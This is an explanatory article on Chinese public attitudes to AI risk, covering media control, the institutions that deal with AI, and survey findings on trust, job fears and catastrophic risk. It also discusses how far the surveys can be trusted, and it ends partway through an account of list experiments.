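# Chinese public opinion and media discourse on AI risk

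## Background: how news, debate and complaint work in China

People in China hold some of the most favourable views of artificial intelligence (AI) recorded in international surveys, but many also expect to lose work to it. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 85% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and 52% of Chinese respondents with a job thought AI was likely to replace that job within five years. An accountant, for example, may use AI every evening and think it good for the country, but still fear losing their job to it.

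Much of China's population has used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video on request. It had 602 million users in China in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). By the end of June 2026 the number had passed 700 million, more than half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Of these users, 76% asked it questions. Both counts come from the China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official statistics on internet use.

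### What "AI risk" covers

The phrase "AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common. Everyday harms affect people as customers and citizens, such as a shop that scans faces without good reason, a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice, or an app that charges a loyal customer more than a new one. Job loss threatens a person's income and standing, and most people who worry about it have not yet experienced it. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or human extinction, or leads to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It includes deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to help build a biological weapon.

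All of these appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide that two organisations under China's internet regulator published in September 2025. The guide groups the risks differently, largely by where they arise. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the categories run from technical faults such as bias, through data leaks and attacks on applications, to wider social damage such as disinformation and crime. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compares the guide with the previous year's version. It finds much blunter language on employment, including a forecast of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", as well as new material on weapons and a recommendation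 for "circuit breakers" that could halt an AI system in an extreme situation. The guide uses "loss of control" both for AI systems that escape human authority and for knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that leaks to the wrong people.

The guide lists nearly thirty risks without clearly ranking them. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary reasons. The party worries about political content, but a citizen anxious about a face scan or redundancy may not share that worry at all.

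Concern about one AI risk is a poor guide to concern about another. Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan has twice asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. He reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that employment ranked sixth in early 2024. In early 2026 it ranked second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of all the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a dozen specialists don't represent the public.

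Surveys of ordinary people in other countries show a similar pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such surveys, cites a 2021 multi-country study in which 53% of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and American research in which 12% feared catastrophic outcomes. The questions and samples differed, so the size of the gap means little, but existential danger was clearly the less common worry. People learn about fraud from their own phones and about job loss from colleagues and headlines, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. These risks also need different remedies, since a ban on needless face scans would not help a dismissed translator and a labour court could not stop a runaway AI system.

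### Who publishes

China is a one-party state in which the Chinese Communist Party controls the executive, the legislature and the judiciary, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026). The party also has direct authority over the media. Its Central Publicity Department, often called the Central Propaganda Department in English, took over the state's news publication functions in a 2018 reorganisation. The department also leads China Media Group, which the same reform created by merging China Central Television (CCTV) with the two national radio services. State Media Monitor's *China*, part of a project mapping government-run media worldwide, covers 17 active organisations, none of which has an independent governing board or a charter protecting its editors.

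State media are outlets run by the party or the government, and three of them matter most for AI. People's Daily is the party's main newspaper. CCTV reaches the mass television audience. Xinhua, the news agency, has the official task of releasing authoritative party and government news, and its own budget documents describe its staff as party people before they are Xinhua people. State Media Monitor calculates that direct state funding made up only 32.3% of Xinhua's income in 2025, but warns that this is not evidence of independence. Smaller state papers, such as Science and Technology Daily and the official union's Workers' Daily, serve particular readerships.

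Commercial media, such as the business magazine Caixin and the technology site 36Kr, earn their money from subscriptions, advertising and events. They have more freedom than People's Daily in subject and tone, especially on business and technology, but they work under the same authority. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedoms, reports in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) that the party steers coverage through ownership, the accreditation of journalists, harsh penalties and daily directives to outlets and websites.

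Self-media (自媒体) are individual or small commercial accounts that publish on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin. A self-media author may be a laid-off programmer with a few hundred readers or a small company with millions. These accounts publish much of the popular commentary on AI. Their income usually depends on attention, so an alarming post about AI may express the author's real fear or may be written to attract clicks.

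Six platforms account for most of the online discussion that researchers and journalists quote.

| Platform | What people do there | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat | Message friends, join group chats, read articles from public accounts | The articles, but not the chats |
| Weibo | Post short public comments and follow a list of trending topics | Most posts, and which topics trend |
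| Zhihu | Ask questions and write long answers, often on technical subjects | Questions, answers and votes |
| Bilibili | Watch longer videos, with viewers' comments moving across the picture | Videos and comments |
| Douyin | Watch short videos; TikTok is its sister app abroad | Videos and comments, in an order the algorithm sets for each user |
| Xiaohongshu | Share illustrated notes on shopping, work and daily life | Notes and comments |

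WeChat is the hardest platform to avoid. Together with Weixin, its version for mainland China, it had 1.414 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*. People spend the most time on video. China Daily's *China records over 1 billion online audiovisual users* (2026) puts average daily viewing at 201 minutes, and 44.6% of new internet users first went online through a short-video app. Written posts on Zhihu or Weibo are easier to search and translate than video, so foreign accounts of Chinese opinion probably rely on them too much. About a fifth of the population is not online.

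### How platforms come to police their users

The Chinese government leaves much of the daily work of censorship to the companies that own the platforms. The process begins with identity checks, which users must pass before they can post on social media. Telecommunications companies must also scan the face of anyone who takes out a new mobile number. Since July 2025 the police ministry has run a national digital identity system, which gives each user a single code to use on every platform that requires verification. People can still hide their identity from other users, but hiding it from the authorities is much harder.

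Administrators of WeChat and similar services closely monitor discussions to enforce government content rules, Freedom House reports. Regulators also run occasional campaigns against particular kinds of content. Around the Spring Festival of 2025, they urged platforms to remove several kinds of material, including posts "provoking extreme opposition" or "fabricating false information". The platforms then removed more than a million items, according to *China*, Freedom House's 2025 report on internet freedom in the country. Officials can have an app removed from the domestic app stores, so a company risks far more by leaving up a post they dislike than by deleting a harmless one. Companies will therefore tend to delete too much, and what counts as too much is rarely written down.

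This makes silence hard to interpret. Few people on the Chinese internet complain about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, although these have become a bitter local issue in the United States. This may reflect indifference rather than censorship. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a student's fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, where residents were indifferent and said the centres had "pretty much no impact". The newsletter adds that weak property rights would leave objectors with little leverage anyway. In another case, a contact told Sheehan about a strike by taxi drivers against driverless cars in Wuhan, but Sheehan could find no trace of it online. The story may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention, and there was no way to tell from outside.

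### Public opinion guidance

Deletion is part of what the party calls public opinion guidance (舆论导向), which means directing what media and platforms stress, play down or remove. Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion*, written for the China Media Project, a research group, traces the term to 1989. On 6 May, with students demonstrating in Beijing, the party leader Zhao Ziyang told propaganda officials that they could open up the news a little without much danger. Newspapers and broadcasters in the capital then covered the students constantly. After the army crushed the protests on 4 June, the party blamed Zhao's press policy for spreading the unrest, and the phrase first appeared in its official criticisms of him. The leadership concluded that the regime's stability depends on control of the media.

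Under the usual definition, media must not publish anything at odds with party policy, must reject news that harms the party's interests, and must stop unwelcome trends from spreading. They must also promote policies and help the public understand them. Where public opinion differs from the party's position, they must bring it into line, which requires officials to know what people think. Sheehan argues that censorship also keeps the party closely informed about what makes people angry or afraid.

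Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, has tightened the practice. He said in a 2016 speech that party and state media must be "surnamed Party", as if they belonged to its family. In 2017 the internet regulator extended the duty beyond journalists with rules that required both providers and users of group chats to "adhere to correct guidance", as Bandurski notes. In principle, someone who complains about AI in a WeChat group has the same obligation as an editor at People's Daily.

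The party also recognises a watchdog role for the press, called "public opinion supervision". In theory this means that the people use the media to supervise the party, but in practice the party supervises the media, according to an older analysis by a United States government commission, the CECC's *People's Daily Editorial Calls on News Media to Strengthen "Supervision" of Public Opinion*. A critical report on AI in a state outlet can therefore be accurate and useful to the public, and still show only that officials were willing to have the subject aired. An editorial that tells readers to stay calm about AI is evidence of how the party wants them to feel, and may also be a sign that officials think people are worried.

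### The institutions that deal with AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and many AI services. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator in those fields. It wrote the most important AI rules of 2021 to 2023, including those on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees. Technology companies came to see it as harsh, but Sheehan reports that it softened its rules on generative AI considerably after OpenAI released ChatGPT and China's leaders began to worry about falling behind.

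The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. According to insiders cited by Sheehan, China's leaders put it in charge of coordinating AI policy in 2023 or 2024 because they did not want a content regulator to dominate the field. Sheehan is unsure whether the NDRC coordinates policy itself or chairs a committee of several ministries. Either way, the arrangement matters for public concern because the NDRC is responsible for growth, which gives it good reason to spread AI quickly, but is also held responsible for unemployment.

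The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (here called the human resources ministry) is responsible for employment. Its local bureaus publicise rulings from labour arbitration, the hearing that normally comes before a lawsuit over dismissal. In January 2026 the ministry promised policy documents on AI's effect on jobs.

Courts decide such disputes when arbitration does not settle them. Party committees supervise the courts and influence appointments and verdicts, though Freedom House notes that routine civil cases get a fairer hearing than those touching politics or powerful interests. One ruling does not bind other courts as a precedent can in the United States, so a worker's win against an employer usually benefits only that worker. However, authorities select some rulings as typical cases (典型案例), which serve as models for similar disputes, and state media publicise them.

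China's only legal union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, has roughly 300 million members but is part of the party apparatus. Its company branches often behave more like a personnel department than an opponent of management, according to ChinaTalk. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell University who studies the federation, told the newsletter that its officials have an impossible job, because the state tells them to represent workers but forbids them to confront employers or lead a strike. Their position is even harder on AI, because the party wants companies to adopt it.

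### What China lacks

China has no competitive national elections, so citizens who fear AI cannot vote for a party that promises to restrain it, the way voters in many democracies could. They vote directly only at the lowest levels, for village committees and county congresses, and officials often keep independent candidates off the ballot. The national legislature approves decisions the leadership has already made.

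Independent unions are illegal in practice. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise one in 2018, the authorities responded with arrests and prison terms. Campaigning groups are in a similar position. Hundreds of thousands of non-governmental organisations are formally registered, but many are government-sponsored and most provide services. Freedom House reports that nearly all the prominent ones that pressed for policy changes have closed under official pressure, including some in fields that used to be fairly safe. A Chinese counterpart to the privacy and AI safety groups that lobby in Washington or Brussels would find it very hard to operate. The constitution guarantees freedom of speech, assembly and association, but the UK Home Office finds that the state restricts all three in practice.

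People in China still complain, both online and in the street. Freedom House's monitoring project recorded nearly 2,500 strikes, gatherings and other actions by workers in 2025, up from about 1,600 the year before. Most were spontaneous. The true number is probably higher, because censors remove footage of protests.

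## What surveys find about Chinese attitudes to AI

Ipsos has run the AI Monitor, its survey of attitudes to AI, every year since 2022. For the latest edition, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Most items are statements that respondents agree or disagree with, such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Ipsos also asks respondents how likely AI is to replace their current job in the next five years.

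| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| They make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| They make me nervous | 40% | 64% |
| AI is likely to replace my current job within five years (people with a job) | 52% | 25% |

Chinese respondents were much more positive than Americans on the first three questions, but on the fourth they were twice as likely to expect the worst. Many Chinese respondents must have had both positive and negative views of AI. If workers were as likely as respondents in general to think AI did more good than harm, at least 37% of Chinese workers thought so and also expected it to take their job. By the same calculation, at least 23% of all Chinese respondents were both excited and nervous.

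Hopes were highest for the national economy, which 77% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve. India came next in the Asia-Pacific region, with 65%. Chinese respondents were more positive about their own work than about the wider job market. In the Ipsos (2024) survey, 72% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve the economy and 62% of those with a job expected it to improve that job, but only 44% expected a better job market and 30% expected a worse one. China ranked first of 32 countries on the economy and on people's own jobs, and seventh on the job market.

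People expect AI both to improve their job and to replace it. These answers conflict less than they seem to, partly because "likely" combines two replies. In 2024, 43% of Chinese respondents thought replacement likely, but only 7% chose "very likely" and the other 36% chose "somewhat likely". In Thailand, 23% chose "very likely". Some respondents may also have understood "replace" to mean that AI would take over most of their tasks and leave them with different ones. The 52% figure for 2026 therefore measures how many people see a real chance of replacement, and does not mean that half the workforce expects to be unemployed.

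In the 2026 survey, 79% of respondents in China said that they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway. This was the highest share in the region, ahead of Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (72%). The lowest share, in Australia, was still 52%. The Chinese figure is probably high partly because so many people there use AI, since the statement applies only to people who do.

### What has changed since 2022

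In Ipsos surveys, the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI was 78% in 2022, 83% in 2024, about 87% in 2025 and 85% in 2026. China was not included in the 2023 survey. The 2025 figure is inferred, because the published report for that year, Ipsos (2025), covers 30 countries but not China. Ipsos gave its unpublished Chinese results for 2025 to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025.

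Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in mainland China in 2024 and gives a precision of plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample that size. A difference between two such samples needs to be about five points to be meaningful. The rise in approval since 2022 is large enough, but the changes since 2024 are not. Excitement has also barely changed, rising from 80% in 2024 to 83% in 2026.

Answers expressing worry have changed more. Nervousness rose from 34% to 40% over the same two years, and the share who thought AI likely to replace their job rose from 43% to 52%. The second comparison is a little rough, because the 2026 figure covers people with a job while Ipsos's 2024 chart gives its base as all adults surveyed. Even so, Chinese respondents seem to have become more anxious about AI without becoming less favourable to it.

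The contrast with American workers is less certain. In Ipsos surveys, the share of Americans expecting AI to replace them at work was 28% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 25% in 2026, although the average across all countries was 36% in both 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 survey, Americans were more likely than Chinese respondents to expect replacement. Such a large rise and complete reversal looks more like the result of an unusual sample or an error than a real change in American opinion. The claim that Chinese workers are twice as likely as Americans to expect replacement therefore rests on the 2026 survey alone.

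### Trust, and the source of Xinhua's 69%

Edelman, an American public relations company, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Fewer than 100 people in the Chinese sample distrusted AI, so Edelman left China out of its comparisons between those who trust AI and those who do not. Age made little difference in China, where 88% of people aged 18 to 34 and 86% of those over 55 trusted AI. Among Americans, the figures were 40% and 23%.

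Chinese respondents were less positive when the same Edelman poll asked how they felt about the growing use of AI. Of these respondents, 54% embraced it, 10% rejected it, and the rest were in between. Together with the poll's result on trust, this means at least 33% trusted AI without embracing its growing use. Among Americans, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it.

Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector*, also published in 2025, puts trust in AI at 72% in China and, again, 32% in the United States. The 72% and the 87% come from separate surveys, so they do not show that trust surged during 2025. Edelman measures change from a November 2023 poll, and Chinese trust had risen nine points since then.

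The widest-ranging study comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, whose researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 92% of Chinese respondents accepted or approved of AI, 89% expected it to bring a range of benefits and 68% were willing to trust it, but 67% were also concerned about negative outcomes. Across this survey and Edelman's, support for AI in China ranges from 54% to 92%, depending on whether the question asks people to embrace AI, trust it or merely accept it. Differences in the questions also explain how 87% can trust AI in one poll while 79% say in another that they don't always trust it, since someone may have confidence in the technology as a whole and still check what a chatbot tells them about a medicine.

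The Melbourne study is probably also the source of a figure used by state media. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, citing only "a recent survey". Six months earlier, Vivian Wang of the New York Times had used the same figure in almost the same words, in an article quoted by the blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Wang attributed it to the KPMG survey of 47 countries and gave the American figure as 35%. Xinhua very likely used the same survey, though its article doesn't confirm this. If it did, the survey had been published more than a year before Xinhua called it recent.

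The 69% in KPMG's Chinese summary is easy to confuse with this number, but it is the share of Chinese respondents who believe that current safeguards are sufficient. The summary's nearest figure on benefits and risks is the 10% who thought that the risks outweigh the benefits.

In surveys by Ipsos, KPMG and Edelman, about one in ten Chinese respondents firmly opposed AI, but the size of the favourable majority depended a good deal on the pollster. Ipsos and KPMG asked similar questions about AI's benefits. The positive answer was 83% in Ipsos's 2024 survey and 69% in KPMG's study with Melbourne, while the negative answer was 10% in both. Edelman's poll also found that 10% rejected the growing use of AI. The positive answers differ because Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, which pushes undecided people to one side, whereas about a fifth of the Melbourne respondents took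 neither side.

The London consultancy Public First surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries on the AI race between China and the United States. It did not poll in China, so the results don't show what Chinese people think. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reported the results in June 2026. Respondents in 11 of the countries tended to think China was ahead, but more people distrusted Chinese models than trusted them.

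### Where China is not unusual

Survey results in several other Asian countries are much like China's. The figures below come from Ipsos's 2024 tables, and respondents in all five countries answered the same questions in the same weeks.

| Ipsos AI Monitor 2024 | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited | Nervous | AI likely to replace own job | AI will improve the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
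| China | 83% | 80% | 34% | 43% | 72% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 76% | 48% | 66% | 54% |
| Thailand | 77% | 76% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| India | 62% | 63% | 51% | 54% | 52% |
| Japan | 48% | 47% | 25% | 35% | 25% |

Indonesian attitudes are the closest match to China's. Ipsos found that 85% of Indonesians saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI in 2025, when it published no Chinese figures, and it found the same share in China in 2026. Indians and Thais are about as excited about AI as Chinese people are, but their levels of nervousness are more than 20 points higher. In 2026, 79% of Indians were excited and 63% were nervous, and the Thai figures were 77% and 61%.

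People in other countries also welcome AI while fearing for their jobs. In 2024 this fear was much more common in Thailand and Indonesia than in China, with about two-thirds of respondents in those two countries thinking AI was likely to replace them. In 2026, 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but 55% thought it would make the job market worse and only 14% thought it would improve it.

Enthusiasm for AI is not shared across Asia. Japanese people are less excited about AI than Chinese people and also less nervous, and in 2024 only a quarter of them expected it to help the economy. The clearer division may be between richer and poorer countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* names China as one of six emerging economies with consistently high use, trust and optimism, along with India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.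 The difference between emerging and advanced economies remained when the researchers allowed for respondents' age and education. South Korea and Singapore, both rich, do not fit this division neatly.

China stands out for how consistently it ranks near the top in optimism about AI. In its Global Trends survey of 50,000 people, Ipsos (2024) ranked China first of 50 markets for belief that AI will have a positive effect on the world. China stands out even more for confidence in AI's economic gains, with a 2024 figure of 72%, 18 points above that of any other country in the AI Monitor. China also combines very high excitement about AI with fairly low nervousness, and among the countries compared here only Indonesia comes close.

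### Everyday harms

Chinese respondents express more concern when asked about everyday harms than when asked general questions about AI. In the Melbourne study, 70% were unsure whether they could trust what they saw online because AI might have generated it, and 86% wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation. The most common problem people reported from using AI was inaccurate results, at 62%. Among those who used AI at work, 73% said it had led them to make mistakes. 58% of respondents worried that AI-generated content or bots could manipulate elections. That answer is hard to interpret because China has no competitive national elections, and some respondents may have been thinking of elections abroad.

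In Ipsos's 2024 survey, half of the Chinese respondents expected AI to lessen online disinformation, a larger share than in any other country surveyed, while 23% expected AI to worsen it. The optimistic respondents may have been thinking of AI as a tool for detecting false content, whereas the Melbourne question about whether online material can be trusted prompts people to think of AI as the author of that material.

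Chinese respondents also had unusual confidence in companies. Two-thirds (66%) trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, twice the American share. In an Edelman survey, 83% of respondents in China trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% in the United States. Still, among Chinese respondents who seldom or never used AI, 43% gave a lack of trust as a reason, a category that includes worries about how their data would be used and protected.

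In the Melbourne survey, 63% of Chinese respondents thought that AI needed regulation, and 69% thought the existing safeguards were sufficient. These answers are consistent if people believe that the government is already doing what is necessary. Only 49% knew of any AI rules or policies in China, so many respondents were expressing general confidence in the authorities rather than judging particular rules.

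### Work and children's prospects

The American bank Citi surveyed 1,800 people in China, of various ages and from cities of different sizes, about how they use AI. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) reports that nearly 70% used an AI chatbot or agent every day, for an average of 49 minutes. Most believed that AI would replace many jobs, but respondents were divided about whether their own jobs were safe. A majority also thought that AI could improve their chances of earning money.

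The heaviest users in Citi's survey, who spend several hours a day with AI, were the most likely both to expect job losses and to see new ways to earn. They also trusted AI's output more than lighter users did. Younger respondents felt the least secure, which Citi links to the exposure of junior positions to AI. Edelman found that young Chinese adults trust AI as much as their elders do, so their insecurity probably has more to do with the labour market they are entering than with dislike of the technology.

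Most of this fear is about the future. Citi's economists had earlier estimated that AI could affect about 31% of jobs in China and put about 9.6% at risk of displacement, but the survey suggested that little of this had happened yet. People were using AI mainly on their own initiative, and formal use by employers was still limited. Where AI had already changed people's work, they often complained of pressure. In the Melbourne study, more than 40% said it had increased their workload or stress.

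How people expect AI to affect them varies with income. Edelman asked respondents whether generative AI was more likely to bring people like them real advantages or to leave them behind. In China, 36% of the poorest quarter expected to be left behind, compared with 21% of the richest. The American figures were 65% and 47%, so the poorest Chinese respondents were more confident than the richest Americans. But the gap between rich and poor was nearly as wide in China, at 15 percentage points compared with 18 in the United States.

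Chinese respondents also trusted employers more than people elsewhere did. In Edelman's poll, 61% thought business leaders were more likely than not to be fully honest with employees about AI-related job cuts, while 70% of Americans thought the opposite. But about two-thirds of Chinese employees said they would be keener on generative AI if they were sure their employer was using it to raise productivity rather than eliminate jobs.

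In April 2026 the Shanghai-based Fudan International School of Finance published a survey of parents with medium to high wealth. Four in five worried that AI could harm their children's job prospects, and 20% had no idea how to prepare for the changes, according to *'Emotional education' to counter AI-driven job uncertainty*, a China Daily article (Zhou, 2026). The article does not give the sample size, and well-off parents are a small part of the population. The result still matters because these families can pay for good schools and tutors, and most of those surveyed were worried anyway.

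The question also differs from the one Ipsos asks. A parent who feels secure in a senior post may see no threat to their own job within five years, yet still wonder whether their eight-year-old daughter will find work in accounting or translation. Surveys that cover only the respondent's current job miss this concern, as well as the concerns of students and unemployed people.

### Catastrophic risk

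Evidence on attitudes to catastrophic AI risk comes mostly from one survey of students. In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates go on to influential careers. Corvino and Li recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each. About 60% of respondents were men.

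On general questions, the students resembled the wider public. Some 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society and 7.5% disagreed, close to the one in ten in the international surveys. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women, at 83% against 76%. Of all the students, 85% supported government regulation of AI and 6% opposed it. There are no comparable figures for these students' views on regulating other technologies, so it is hard to say how much of that support is specific to AI.

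When asked whether AI could threaten the existence of the human race, 17% of the students agreed, 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li modelled the question on a YouGov poll in the United States, in which 44% of adults called such an outcome very or somewhat likely. The results are only loosely comparable, because the students attended elite universities while the YouGov poll covered adults of all kinds, and because agreeing that something is possible differs from calling it likely.

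The students also ranked AI last in a list of possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults did the same when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. In both countries, people were comparing AI with dangers they already knew from history or the news.

When the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, surveillance came first, with 27% making it their top choice. The threat to human existence had the second-largest number of first choices, but came third, behind misinformation, when the researchers counted the full rankings. A student could therefore think AI was unlikely to cause extinction and still rank extinction among its worst dangers. Half of the students expected AI to eventually become more intelligent than humans, and a third did not.

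The students were more likely to oppose (43%) than support (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, an idea made famous by an open letter in 2023. American polls on similar questions found majorities in favour. However, 61% of the students thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

There is almost no survey data on the general population. The closest is a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing. It also asked about a pause, and 27% supported halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Another 6% wanted to halt all research on large models for that time. In the same survey, 91% favoured compulsory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services. Support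 for a pause suggests some concern about powerful AI, but people can want one for many reasons, including fear for their jobs.

There appear to be no published survey results on whether the general Chinese public thinks AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The Ipsos question about nervousness doesn't measure this, because respondents may be nervous about voice-cloning scams, losing their income or human extinction. The student survey doesn't show what the general public thinks either, because it covered about a thousand students at two exceptional universities, and they answered when China had well under half as many generative AI users as it does now.

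## How far the survey findings can be trusted

Ipsos recruits its Chinese respondents from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Its finding that 85% of people in China see more benefits than drawbacks in AI is therefore based on how panel members answered one question in Chinese. Several kinds of error could make this figure differ from the whole population's view. Most would make China look too favourable to AI, but some would exaggerate worry, and the effect of translation is hard to predict.

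### Who answers

Ipsos advises readers to treat its Chinese results as the views of a more "connected" part of the population, because its respondents tend to be more urban, better educated and better off than the country as a whole. Quotas reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) set quotas so that their online sample of 1,602 adults would resemble China's internet users. Their respondents were still younger and better educated, which they describe as typical of online surveys in China. The fifth of the population that is not online could not take part.

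Figures on AI use depend heavily on who is surveyed. The recruitment platform Zhaopin and several universities found that 97.5% of professionals used AI at least once a week and 47.8% used it daily, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). *AI Usage Among Chinese Workers Significantly Exceeds the Global Average*, a survey of workers more generally by the payroll company ADP, reports that 73% used AI several times a week and 26% nearly every day. In the official count for June 2026, just over half the population used generative AI even occasionally, so the Zhaopin figure is far too high to apply to the country as a whole.

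The people online panels miss probably use AI less and have less reason to like it, so their absence should make the results too favourable. It could make job fears look either higher or lower than they are. Office workers are more exposed to chatbots than farmers are, and the heaviest users in Citi's survey were the most likely to expect job losses, so a panel full of office workers and heavy users may overstate the fear of replacement. But Edelman found that poorer respondents were more likely to expect AI to leave them behind, and panels probably include too few poorer people.

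The Melbourne researchers adjusted for age and education, which is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment can only use answers from people who took part. A 60-year-old villager who fills in online surveys probably thinks about technology differently from one without a smartphone.

### How the questions shape the answers

Ipsos's agree-or-disagree statements are open to agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. This bias varies between countries. The Chinese results in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, may partly reflect it. On scales from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, Chinese respondents averaged 5.24 on statements about AI's benefits and 4.56 on statements about its risks. They rated the appropriateness of an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement at 4.98 on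 average, and the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable also averaged 4.98. Some respondents may be torn, or may see defence as a special case, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern.

Agreement bias cannot explain the contrast between China and the United States, however. It would raise agreement with both "AI makes me excited" and "AI makes me nervous", yet Chinese respondents were much less likely than Americans to say they were nervous. Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes any bias that affects both equally. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, the result was plus 43 points in China and minus 31 in the United States. Agreement bias distorts a single figure, such as the 85%, more than it distorts this difference. National differences in how readily people agree may also explain part of the contrast within Asia, since Thais agreed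 readily with both statements and Japanese respondents with neither.

Answers also depend on what the question is about. Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which is likely to make people think of a translation app or a shopping assistant, and does not mention catastrophe. People can approve of such products and still think that AI could end in disaster. Among the students whom Corvino and Li surveyed, 17% saw a threat to human existence but only 7.5% disagreed that AI would do more good than harm, so more than half of those who saw the threat must have been favourable or neutral about AI overall. The Ipsos wording probably raises approval in every country, so it affects the level of approval more than the differences between countries.

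Translation can raise or lower a result. "Nervous" has several Chinese equivalents, including 紧张, which suggests tension before an exam, and 担心, which is closer to ordinary worry. Word choice matters even more in the question about job replacement. A translator could render "likely" as 很可能, which implies good odds, or as 有可能, which means little more than "possible", so many more people would choose it. In 2024, most of the Chinese respondents who expected replacement chose the weaker option, "somewhat likely", so the figure is sensitive to the translation. Comparing results within China from year to year is safer, provided the wording stays the same.

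Pollsters leave some questions out of their surveys in China. In 2026 Ipsos asked about political advertisements made with AI in all of its 32 countries except China. The reason may be caution, or that China has no competitive national elections, although the Melbourne researchers did ask Chinese respondents about election manipulation. Researchers have run political surveys in China since the 1980s and still do in the tighter climate under Xi, according to the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics. Leaving a question out can remove a topic on which people might have been less favourable to AI, though it does not distort the answers to the other questions.

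### Approval and fear

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that seems approved of, even when an honest answer would be safe. China's government promotes AI and many employers want their staff to use it, so respondents may overstate their approval of AI to seem modern. They may also hide fears about their jobs, because few people like to say that a machine could do their work. The effect is probably weaker in online surveys, which have no interviewer.

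Preference falsification means giving a public answer that differs from one's private view because the true answer seems risky. It is more likely the more closely a question touches the state. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of people in China who use the chatbots DeepSeek and ChatGPT, asked whether officials were trustworthy in dealing with the challenges of AI and whether the government really carried out its AI policies. The questionnaire promised anonymity, but people who must verify their identity to post online may not believe this. Calling officials untrustworthy could seem dangerous, whereas admitting that a chatbot makes you nervous carries hardly any risk. The Melbourne question on whether existing safeguards are sufficient falls in between, so its 69% is more open to doubt than the answers about excitement.

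### How a list experiment works

Researchers can estimate this concealment with a list experiment, which measures how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual revealing it. Suppose 90% of people say they trust the central government when a researcher asks them directly. The researcher then randomly divides 2,000 new people into two groups of 1,000.

The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and the second group sees the same three plus "I trust the central government". People in both groups report only how many of the statements apply to them. The answers average 1.4 in the first group and 2.1 in the second.

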